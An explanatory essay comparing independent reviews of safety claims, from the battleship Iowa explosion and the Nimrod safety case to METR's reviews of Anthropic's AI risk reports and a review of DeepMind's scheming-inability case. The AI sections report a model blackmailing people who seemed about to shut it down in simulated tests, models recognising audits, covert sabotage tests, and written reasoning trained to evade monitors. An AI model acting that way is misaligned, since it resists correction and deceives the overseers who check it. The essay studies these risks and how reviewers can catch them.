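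The Los Angeles Times' *Cause of Blast on Battleship Iowa Eludes New Probe* mistakenly reported 1 in 16 as the probability that the explosion was an accident. Sandia had estimated how often a fast overram would cause an explosion. The probability that a particular explosion was an accident also depends on how common fast overrams and sabotage are. Suppose a fast overram happened once in every 10,000 loadings. If 1 in 70 of them caused an explosion, there would be one such explosion in about 700,000 loadings. Before considering any other evidence, sabotage would be the more likely explanation only if sailors blew up their own guns more often than that.

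Nobody knows either rate. But GAO found six earlier fatal powder explosions in American battleship turrets since about 1900, and the Navy had attributed all of them to accidents. This is some reason to suspect an accident on *Iowa* too, although none of the six had the cause that Sandia proposed.

### What the Navy conceded

In August 1990 the Navy sent another battleship, *Wisconsin*, to the Persian Gulf and wanted her to be able to fire. Frank Conahan of GAO described the precautions to a House subcommittee that November (Conahan 1990, *Battleships*). *Wisconsin* would use the type of powder that had exploded on *Iowa* only in bags with no trim layer, and bags of other powder would have at least 20 trim pellets. The Navy also painted a yellow mark at the lever's proper position for ramming. Sandia agreed that the new bags made an accidental explosion very unlikely, and the Navy lifted the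 ban for *Wisconsin*. The Navy could make these changes without accepting Sandia's explanation of the *Iowa* explosion.

*Wisconsin* and *Missouri* then fired 1,182 rounds without incident before and during the Gulf War. This is evidence that the guns were safe after the changes, but only weak evidence about the safety of the bags *Iowa* had used in 1989.

On 17 October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the Chief of Naval Operations, announced that the Navy could not determine the exact cause of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Apologizes for Tying Sailor to Blast* (1991) reported that he called the original finding a "qualified opinion" that many people had taken as conclusive, and offered Hartwig's family his "sincere regrets". Deseret News' *Navy's Apology Pleases Father of Gunner Blamed in Ship Blast* (1991) reported that another admiral delivered the apology to Hartwig's parents at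 their home in Cleveland.

Kelso also said that the Navy would not imply that a dead man was to blame without "clear and convincing proof", according to Stars and Stripes (1991). This reversed the burden of proof from 1989, when the Navy had accused Hartwig largely because it could not find an accidental cause.

Kelso still did not accept that an overram had caused the explosion. He said that the test explosion was a low-probability event under laboratory conditions and would be even harder to reproduce in a real turret. This objection is weak, because any explanation of such a rare disaster will involve something improbable. But Sandia could not prove its explanation either. It called a fast overram a "possible cause", and concluded that it could not determine the rammer's speed from the lever or the marks the rammer had left. It also could not say why the crew had rammed the powder too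 far. More drop tests would have improved the estimate of how likely an explosion was, but they could not have shown what happened in the gun room that morning.

Kelso defended the first investigation as an honest attempt to weigh the evidence, but he ordered the Navy never again to leave such an inquiry to an informal board of one officer.

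## The Nimrod safety case and its independent adviser, 2002 to 2009

A Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and a second company, QinetiQ, had approved it as independent adviser. The Nimrod therefore had an outside reviewer before the fire, whereas Congress had to find one after the *Iowa* explosion. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the same record and found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

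### Fuel beside a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a military version of the Comet airliner, and XV230, the aircraft that burned, was the first to enter RAF service, in 1969. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the basic fault was that fuel could at any time touch pipes in the bottom of the fuselage that were as hot as 400 degrees.

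According to the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems succeeded both firms, so in preparing the safety case it had to look for mistakes in its predecessors' designs.

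Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. It collected in a bay that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach, and the hot duct ignited it. Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE first responded to the review by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined". That is fair about the source of the fuel, on which Haddon-Cave and the coroner at the 2008 inquest disagreed. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and a sound safety case would have dealt with the duct however fuel might reach it.

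### Open and unclassified hazards

Military rules required safety cases for aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE did the first two phases, in which it had to identify and assess the hazards. The Ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, then had to deal with whatever BAE had not resolved.

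BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated how serious they were. A hazard could be both, so between 40% and 70% of the list was unfinished. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the hot duct, was both, so BAE's engineers had recorded the danger that later destroyed XV230 but had not properly assessed it.

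Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Much of that record was less relevant than it looked, because Nimrods had no permanent refuelling equipment for the first 20 years, and the RAF began using them much more heavily only in the late 1990s, when they were already old. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed people, much as NASA had grown used to scorched O-rings. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the newer of the two hot ducts burst on another Nimrod, XV227.

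The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss in Scotland knew most about its condition. They had no part in drawing up the safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them had heard of it.

### Approval at the handover meetings

BAE presented its results to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. According to the summary reprinted by Parallel Project Training, BAE gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, it had only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

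QinetiQ, a defence technology company that the government had privatised, had not built the Nimrod and so had no design to defend. But it sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. It did not check how BAE had rated the risks, or whether the reports contained evidence that the risks had been reduced. It then signed off the work, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards, without reading any of the reports. BAE's concealment is a poor excuse, because an independent adviser is there partly in case the people presenting the work are not candid, and anyone who had gone through the hazard list could have counted the open entries.

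An adviser that approves reports without reading them approves nearly every flawed one, so its approval is no evidence of safety. The Ministry may even have been worse off than with no adviser, because officials who saw that QinetiQ had signed off would naturally assume that someone there had examined the work, and so had less reason to examine it themselves.

QinetiQ never clarified its role as adviser, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The team gave management of the work to a relatively junior person, whom it did not supervise adequately, and did not read BAE's reports carefully. In the last phase, the team rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

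Air Commodore George Baber, who led the team, told the 2008 inquest that the hazard assessment contained a mistake. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he also thought nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known in 2004 what they knew by the inquest. But BAE's list already included the crucial information in 2004.

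Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. He was probably right, because a correct rating of H73 would have been hard to ignore. But he may have been slightly too confident. The burst duct on XV227 was also hard to ignore, and the Ministry did not treat it as the "wake up call" he thought it should have been.

Reviewers in other industries had made similar mistakes. Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector who had complained to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails. He said they checked whether a company was following its safety case but seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, pointed out that writing a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and that too often nobody involved had the skills to challenge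 one.

### Haddon-Cave's review of the same record

Des Browne, the Defence Secretary, appointed Haddon-Cave in December 2007 to examine how the Ministry had made sure that Nimrods were safe to fly and who was responsible for any failures. The review was not a statutory inquiry under the Inquiries Act, so he could not compel witnesses. He worked in the Ministry's premises with some of its staff on loan. The London Review of Books article nevertheless argued that his conclusions left no doubt about his independence. They are at least good evidence of it, because a report that blamed only BAE and QinetiQ would have suited the Ministry better.

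Haddon-Cave also did far more work than QinetiQ had. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he spent some 20 months studying many thousands of documents, some from the 1930s, interviewing hundreds of witnesses of all ranks and visiting numerous sites. This let him compare what BAE had written about the hazards with what it had told its customer. An earlier RAF board of inquiry had been unable to decide whether the fuel had escaped during refuelling or leaked from a coupling or pipe. Haddon-Cave found new evidence and judged an overflow during refuelling more likely.

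Like the Rogers Commission, he knew before he started which part had failed, so he knew which of the hazards to look up. But even without hindsight, it was clear that QinetiQ should have read the reports.

Haddon-Cave's terms of reference required him to issue an interim report at once if he found anything that affected the immediate safety of the Nimrods still flying. He never did so, though the coroner had recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave said that the coroner had misunderstood a British standard under which risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator can meet this standard while leaving some known risks in place, if removing them would cost far more than the extra safety is worth. The two men were applying different standards of safety, so further evidence about pipes and fuel would not have been enough to settle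 their disagreement.

Haddon-Cave named ten people, according to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, a press report archived by News Sniffer. Three were managers at BAE, three worked on the project team and two worked at QinetiQ. The other two were the successive Chiefs of Defence Logistics from 1999 to 2004, who had overseen a drive to cut costs by 20% in five years. His test, quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, was whether people had fallen below the standards reasonably expected of them "given their rank, roles and responsibilities". He named people who failed this test only where he thought it necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest.

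Naming people makes a reviewer's allegations specific enough to dispute, and it stops an organisation from apologising for "failings" that no particular person committed. It can also have serious consequences for those named. Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched* reported that by December 2009 the RAF police were investigating after the review named two serving officers. Witnesses may also say less to the next reviewer, particularly one who cannot compel them to talk. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to encourage people to report mistakes, and the threat of public criticism could easily discourage them from doing so. His test reduced this conflict by sparing people whose mistakes were reasonable for someone in their position.

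A self-published critique, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence and that the failures began well before 1998, the date he gave. The second complaint has some support in his report, which quotes an official warning from July 1998 about "ever-reducing resources", so the pressure on the Nimrod fleet had started before either of the logistics chiefs took office. This is a reason to blame them less, but it does not affect his findings about the safety case.

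BAE apologised the day after Haddon-Cave published his report. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures" and accepted full responsibility for them. Admitting a failure to follow procedures is much less serious than admitting to deliberately hiding unfinished work from a customer. QinetiQ said it needed time to digest the report before responding in detail, and would seek to learn from it.

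### What the Ministry changed

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, but he thought the Ministry's had become a way of producing paper. A Ministry standard defined a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe". People who start from that conclusion tend to collect support for it instead of looking for reasons why the system might be dangerous. AI developers who write risk reports about their own models face the same temptation. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" instead, defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

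He also wanted these documents to be short and easy to understand. Consultants had padded the ones they wrote to justify their invoices, and had given trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They also drew charts, some of them yards long, that broke the claim of safety into smaller claims. Haddon-Cave warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the risk cases themselves, with a major role for the crews and engineers who used the equipment.

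The people who know a machine best can write its risk case in-house without giving up independence, one of Haddon-Cave's four guiding principles, if somebody independent checks it. BAE wrote the Nimrod's safety case without the operators, and QinetiQ did not check it. Haddon-Cave's own plan did not fully separate writing from checking, since he wanted the regulator to own the risk cases and help write them, which would have left it checking some of its own work.

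The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). The most important change was the creation of this authority, which began work in April 2010. The Ministry had promised in *MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty* (2009) that the authority would include an independent body to audit and scrutinise air safety. The Ministry refused to rename safety cases, but the authority's manual on them, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as its example of what can go wrong.

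The Ministry also refused to let the new authority decide when an aircraft could enter service. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes the government's explanation that the service chiefs must keep this responsibility while the authority provides "full assurance". A good argument for this division is that a regulator that had approved an aircraft might later be reluctant to admit it was unsafe, but the division leaves the decision with the services that need the aircraft to fly.

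Since the review, the Ministry has also made named "duty holders" responsible for risks to life. A commanding officer can accept minor risks, but more senior people must decide on major ones, as Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*. The person responsible is therefore known before an accident, whereas Haddon-Cave had to work it out afterwards. Spayne and colleagues consider the system effective for conventional equipment but not for AI-controlled weapons, because one set of authorities certifies machines, another trains people, and neither has the expertise to check the data used to train an AI model.

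## Outside reviews of Anthropic's written risk reports, 2025 to 2026

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the danger from its AI models, together with two reviews of it, one by METR and one by a team of Anthropic employees. METR spent two months on the report, whereas QinetiQ had approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE's reports. One of METR's questions led Anthropic to discover that it had probably given METR a wrong answer, but METR still agreed that the risk was low. In 2026 METR was more critical of a later report, and Anthropic disclosed a failure in its safeguards that it had not noticed for months.

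### The case that Claude Opus 4 was safe

Anthropic (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model, without a person directing it, acts against its developer's intentions and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began, was "very low, but not completely negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a set limit. Haddon-Cave had proposed "risk case" for a similar reason.

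The argument depends on three claims about the model.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Anthropic's main evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | It made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, as earlier models had | Agreed |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | It did poorly in three tests of covert sabotage | Mostly agreed |
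| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | An audit with over a dozen methods, and monitoring of the model in use, found no sign of them | Mostly agreed |

In one of the sabotage tests, Opus 4 had to do an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and automated monitors can read that text. When this feature was on, the model always mentioned the secret task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic admitted that better prompting might have produced more skilful sabotage.

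The audit behind the third claim had found that, in extreme simulated situations, the model sometimes tried to blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. Anthropic argued that this was rare and hard to provoke, and that the model nearly always described openly what it was doing, so the behaviour did not indicate a hidden goal.

Anthropic then considered nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or tampering with the data used to train later models. Routes that take many separate harmful acts require persistent goals, which the third claim makes unlikely, and routes that take difficult, well-hidden acts require abilities that the first two claims rule out. The argument is weakest for routes that require neither, such as leaking the company's secrets in one easy step. Anthropic wrote that it was least able to rule out this route, but also thought it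 was the furthest removed from catastrophe.

It had tested Opus 4 ten times in each of 11 simulated scenarios in which the model came across severe wrongdoing at an AI company, and the model never leaked anything. If the 110 runs were independent, the true leak rate in such situations could be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Runs of the same scenario are not really independent, so the true rate could be higher.

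Anthropic gave no probability for the overall risk, because it did not think anyone understood the nine routes well enough to agree on one.

### An answer that Anthropic corrected

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had the unredacted report from 20 August and later received a draft of the internal review. Anthropic also gave them sample data from its audit and the evidence behind its earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger threshold.

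METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm in writing. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing down deceptive or harmful reasoning. Monitors depend on that text, and such penalties may teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning without abandoning them.

Anthropic first replied that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic blamed internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". It had already moved away from the practice in newer models, and wrote that working with METR had sped up some of its changes.

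Different people at Anthropic apparently had different information, which is an innocent reason for conflicting testimony. METR did not have to decide whom to believe, because Anthropic checked again when asked a more specific question. But Anthropic did the checking itself, so it could have repeated its first answer if it had wanted to deceive its reviewers.

METR tried to guard against this. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, which resembles Feynman's slips of paper. It also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, so that anyone who spotted an error could object. Both precautions make sense, but the more employees read the answers, the fewer are left to interview who haven't seen them.

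Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview gives little protection against a false answer, especially since an employee may know nothing about most of the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

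### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, including that each of the nine routes contributed little risk. It disagreed mainly about the model's ability to hide its reasoning. Anthropic's evidence concerned complex tasks, but a model might recognise a test, or act on a simple bad motive, without having to write anything down. METR thought training could have taught Opus 4 to do this. The corrected answer about training pressure strengthened this objection.

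The same objection weakens the claim about dangerous goals, because a model that recognises an audit might behave well only during the audit. Anthropic had found clear signs that Opus 4 suspected a test in about 5% of its automated audit conversations, and saw no significant change in behaviour then. But that figure includes only the conversations in which the model wrote down its suspicion.

METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, mainly tampering with safety research or training data. The difficulty depends heavily on the company's precautions, and METR thought that current systems could conceivably succeed without them.

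METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's very limited abilities. This reasoning weakens as the technology improves. Anthropic acknowledged this and expected that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its tests. Its conclusion did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two newer models that had already shown worrying signs of recognising when they were being tested.

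Anthropic changed its text considerably but kept its conclusion. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public more about the redacted evidence comparing Opus 4 with other models. METR judged the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

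Anthropic read METR's review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but METR reported that this led to no changes. The review's summary calls the risk "low", while its body calls it "very low". Anthropic later treated these as two different ratings.

METR also recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents and share them with reviewers. This was probably its most useful suggestion, because a company that keeps poor records can truthfully report that it has found no worrying incidents. METR also wanted Anthropic to develop harder tests of ability and test its monitors on models known to misbehave.

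### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the second review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, one of the report's authors said that the team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and analyzed many results itself. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues wrote that both reviews had raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence, and that they themselves did not endorse every concern.

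Employees know where to look and do not have to wait for answers, but they may share the company's assumptions. According to Anthropic, it was METR's questions that exposed the confusion about training, even though the internal team had at least as much access. METR also read the team's draft early in its own review, so the two verdicts were not fully independent.

### The reports of 2026

The pilot had been for practice, and no decision depended on it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally clear but that more analysis would improve the report in places. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's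 assessment of the overall level of risk, but doubted that the company's tests for bad goals were as sensitive as it believed. METR also reviewed a revised text that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

Anthropic had planned to publish this report shortly after releasing the model, and METR's reviews followed on 12 March. The reviewers could therefore improve the document but not delay the release.

METR was more critical of another report that February, which covered several kinds of risk. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that, even allowing for changes Anthropic planned to make, the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but METR's willingness to withhold approval makes its favourable verdicts on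 the sabotage reports somewhat more informative.

METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences, as it had for Opus 4.6. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers thought before Anthropic responded. For the 2025 pilot, readers know only how many issues an earlier draft listed.

Anthropic published its next general report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because the best tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR's objections had pointed in this direction, but that is not enough to show that METR caused the change.

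The most serious disclosure concerned chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in filtering lasted eleven months. According to the blog post, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of these weapons, but to no higher than low. METR's two earlier reviews had covered sabotage and automated research, not chemical and biological weapons.

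SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. This kind of review requires different expertise from METR's, because the reviewer has to judge whether a test measures skills that would help a person make a weapon. But a biologist is no more able than anyone else to discover from a written report that a filter was switched off.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

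These reports now come under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Its section on outside review sets rules for how reviewers are selected, when they work, what access they have, and what their reviews contain. This section first appeared in version 3.0, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions set danger levels in advance and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place.

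In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. This makes it harder for managers to avoid a review or hire someone lenient. But the trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and the company can rewrite the policy, which went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months.

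### A review without secret access

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini did not have enough of both. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested this argument using published material. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

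Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy with human employees.

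The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying bad code. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because it shows that a single change accepted by ordinary checks can do enormous damage. Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, and an AI system that caused damage on purpose might need some stealth to get its change accepted, though perhaps not as much as DeepMind assumed.

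Anybody can check this criticism, because the argument and the counterexamples are public, but readers cannot check METR's statement that redacted evidence supports extending Anthropic's conclusion to another model, Claude Opus 4.1. However, METR could ask for missing information, whereas Barrett and colleagues did not know whether DeepMind's missing hazard analyses were secret or had never existed. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model.

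| Flaw | Reviewer with published material | Reviewer with the unredacted report and staff answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the argument | Can usually find it | Can find it and ask the company to fill it |
| Missing evidence | Can see that nobody has published it, but not whether it exists | Can request it and report a refusal |
| False evidence | Can find it only if it contradicts something public | Can sometimes find it by questioning staff, but may have to rely on the company to check |

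False evidence is the hardest of these to find, even when everyone is honest. If METR had asked early in 2026 whether Anthropic's filters covered every conversation they were meant to, the staff would probably have said yes, because they had not noticed the gap. To find it, a reviewer would have had to inspect the system's logs or send test requests through each part of the system.

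## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, August to November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research on AI. In its earlier reviews, METR had checked arguments Anthropic wrote. This time it gathered evidence and estimated for itself that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with the help of AI. METR published this conclusion on 5 November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

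### Why the pace of research matters for safety

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, often to build better models. If each new model helps more than the last, progress can accelerate even without more staff or computers. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. METR was asking about a milder effect, but it was still worried because, it wrote, a large acceleration could make extreme and risky capabilities appear suddenly. A company that expects two years to prepare its safeguards might have only one.

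Faster research also leaves outsiders further behind. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and had released none of them when METR published. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products would have missed the latest part of the trend. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that when models help to build their successors, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

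### Two versions of the August claim

Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August 2026 risk report, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). According to Benzinga (2026), this meant that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor was above 2 overall. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling this roughly two instead of less than two.

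The public sentence was literally true of an estimate of 1.97, and perhaps nobody at Anthropic meant to mislead. But readers would probably have imagined a figure well below 2, and they could not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. A reviewer with only the public text would have had no number to check.

### Internal figures from 1.5 to 12

Anthropic's staff and documents had produced many other estimates of how much AI was helping. They look contradictory, but they measure different things.

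| Evidence | Increase | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times | Speed-up of research |
| Private risk report, August 2026 | just under 2 times | Speed of research compared with no AI |
| Anthropic's earlier productivity claim for its Mythos model | 4 times | Employees' productivity |
| Code merged, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines of code per engineer per day |
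| Staff polls, October 2026 | about 12 times | Employees' opinions of their own productivity |

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi.

The figure for code is precise, but it is a poor measure of research. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compared several standard economic models to try to work out what the figure implied, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

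A simple model shows how eight times as much code could mean only twice as much research. Suppose that research output depends on coding and on everything else a researcher does, and that coding has a weight of one third. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of

8^(1/3) = 2

With a weight of one half, it would rise by a factor of 2.8. Kwa cautioned that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. He also noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but a second person had not.

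Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized the fourfold claim. It proposed that the claim should mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, without getting tired. The extra speed would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as to coding. It considered a fourfold gain very unlikely under this definition.

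The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, those who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People voting on Slack could see one another's answers, unlike the engineers who filled in Feynman's slips of paper.

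In its May review, METR had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for other reasons. It wrote that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Even if the employees were right, Anthropic's models would not be improving 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for people's work and five for training a model. If the people become 12 times as fast, their work takes less than half a week, but the training still takes five weeks. The whole project takes about five and a half weeks, so it is only about 1.85 times as fast.

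### What METR had access to

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also saw the company's surveys, its analyses of whether AI was speeding up research, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

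METR interviewed about 15 employees, compared with only one by the time it published its 2025 review. The two organisations had agreed in advance on a broad scope for the interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models. It therefore studied Anthropic's records of the models' performance, and could not confirm by experiment that the models were as capable as their scores implied.

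METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about this subject. They met METR frequently, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Their help let a small team deal with an unfamiliar set of records. But it also meant that METR relied partly on the company to choose and interpret data, as it had relied on Anthropic in 2025 to recheck the company's own answer about training.

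METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use. METR used them mostly to analyse data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR.

### How METR arrived at "around twice"

The public part of METR's case depends mostly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

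The newer unreleased models made a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible. With only the public models, as thezvi points out, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees gained access, which put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

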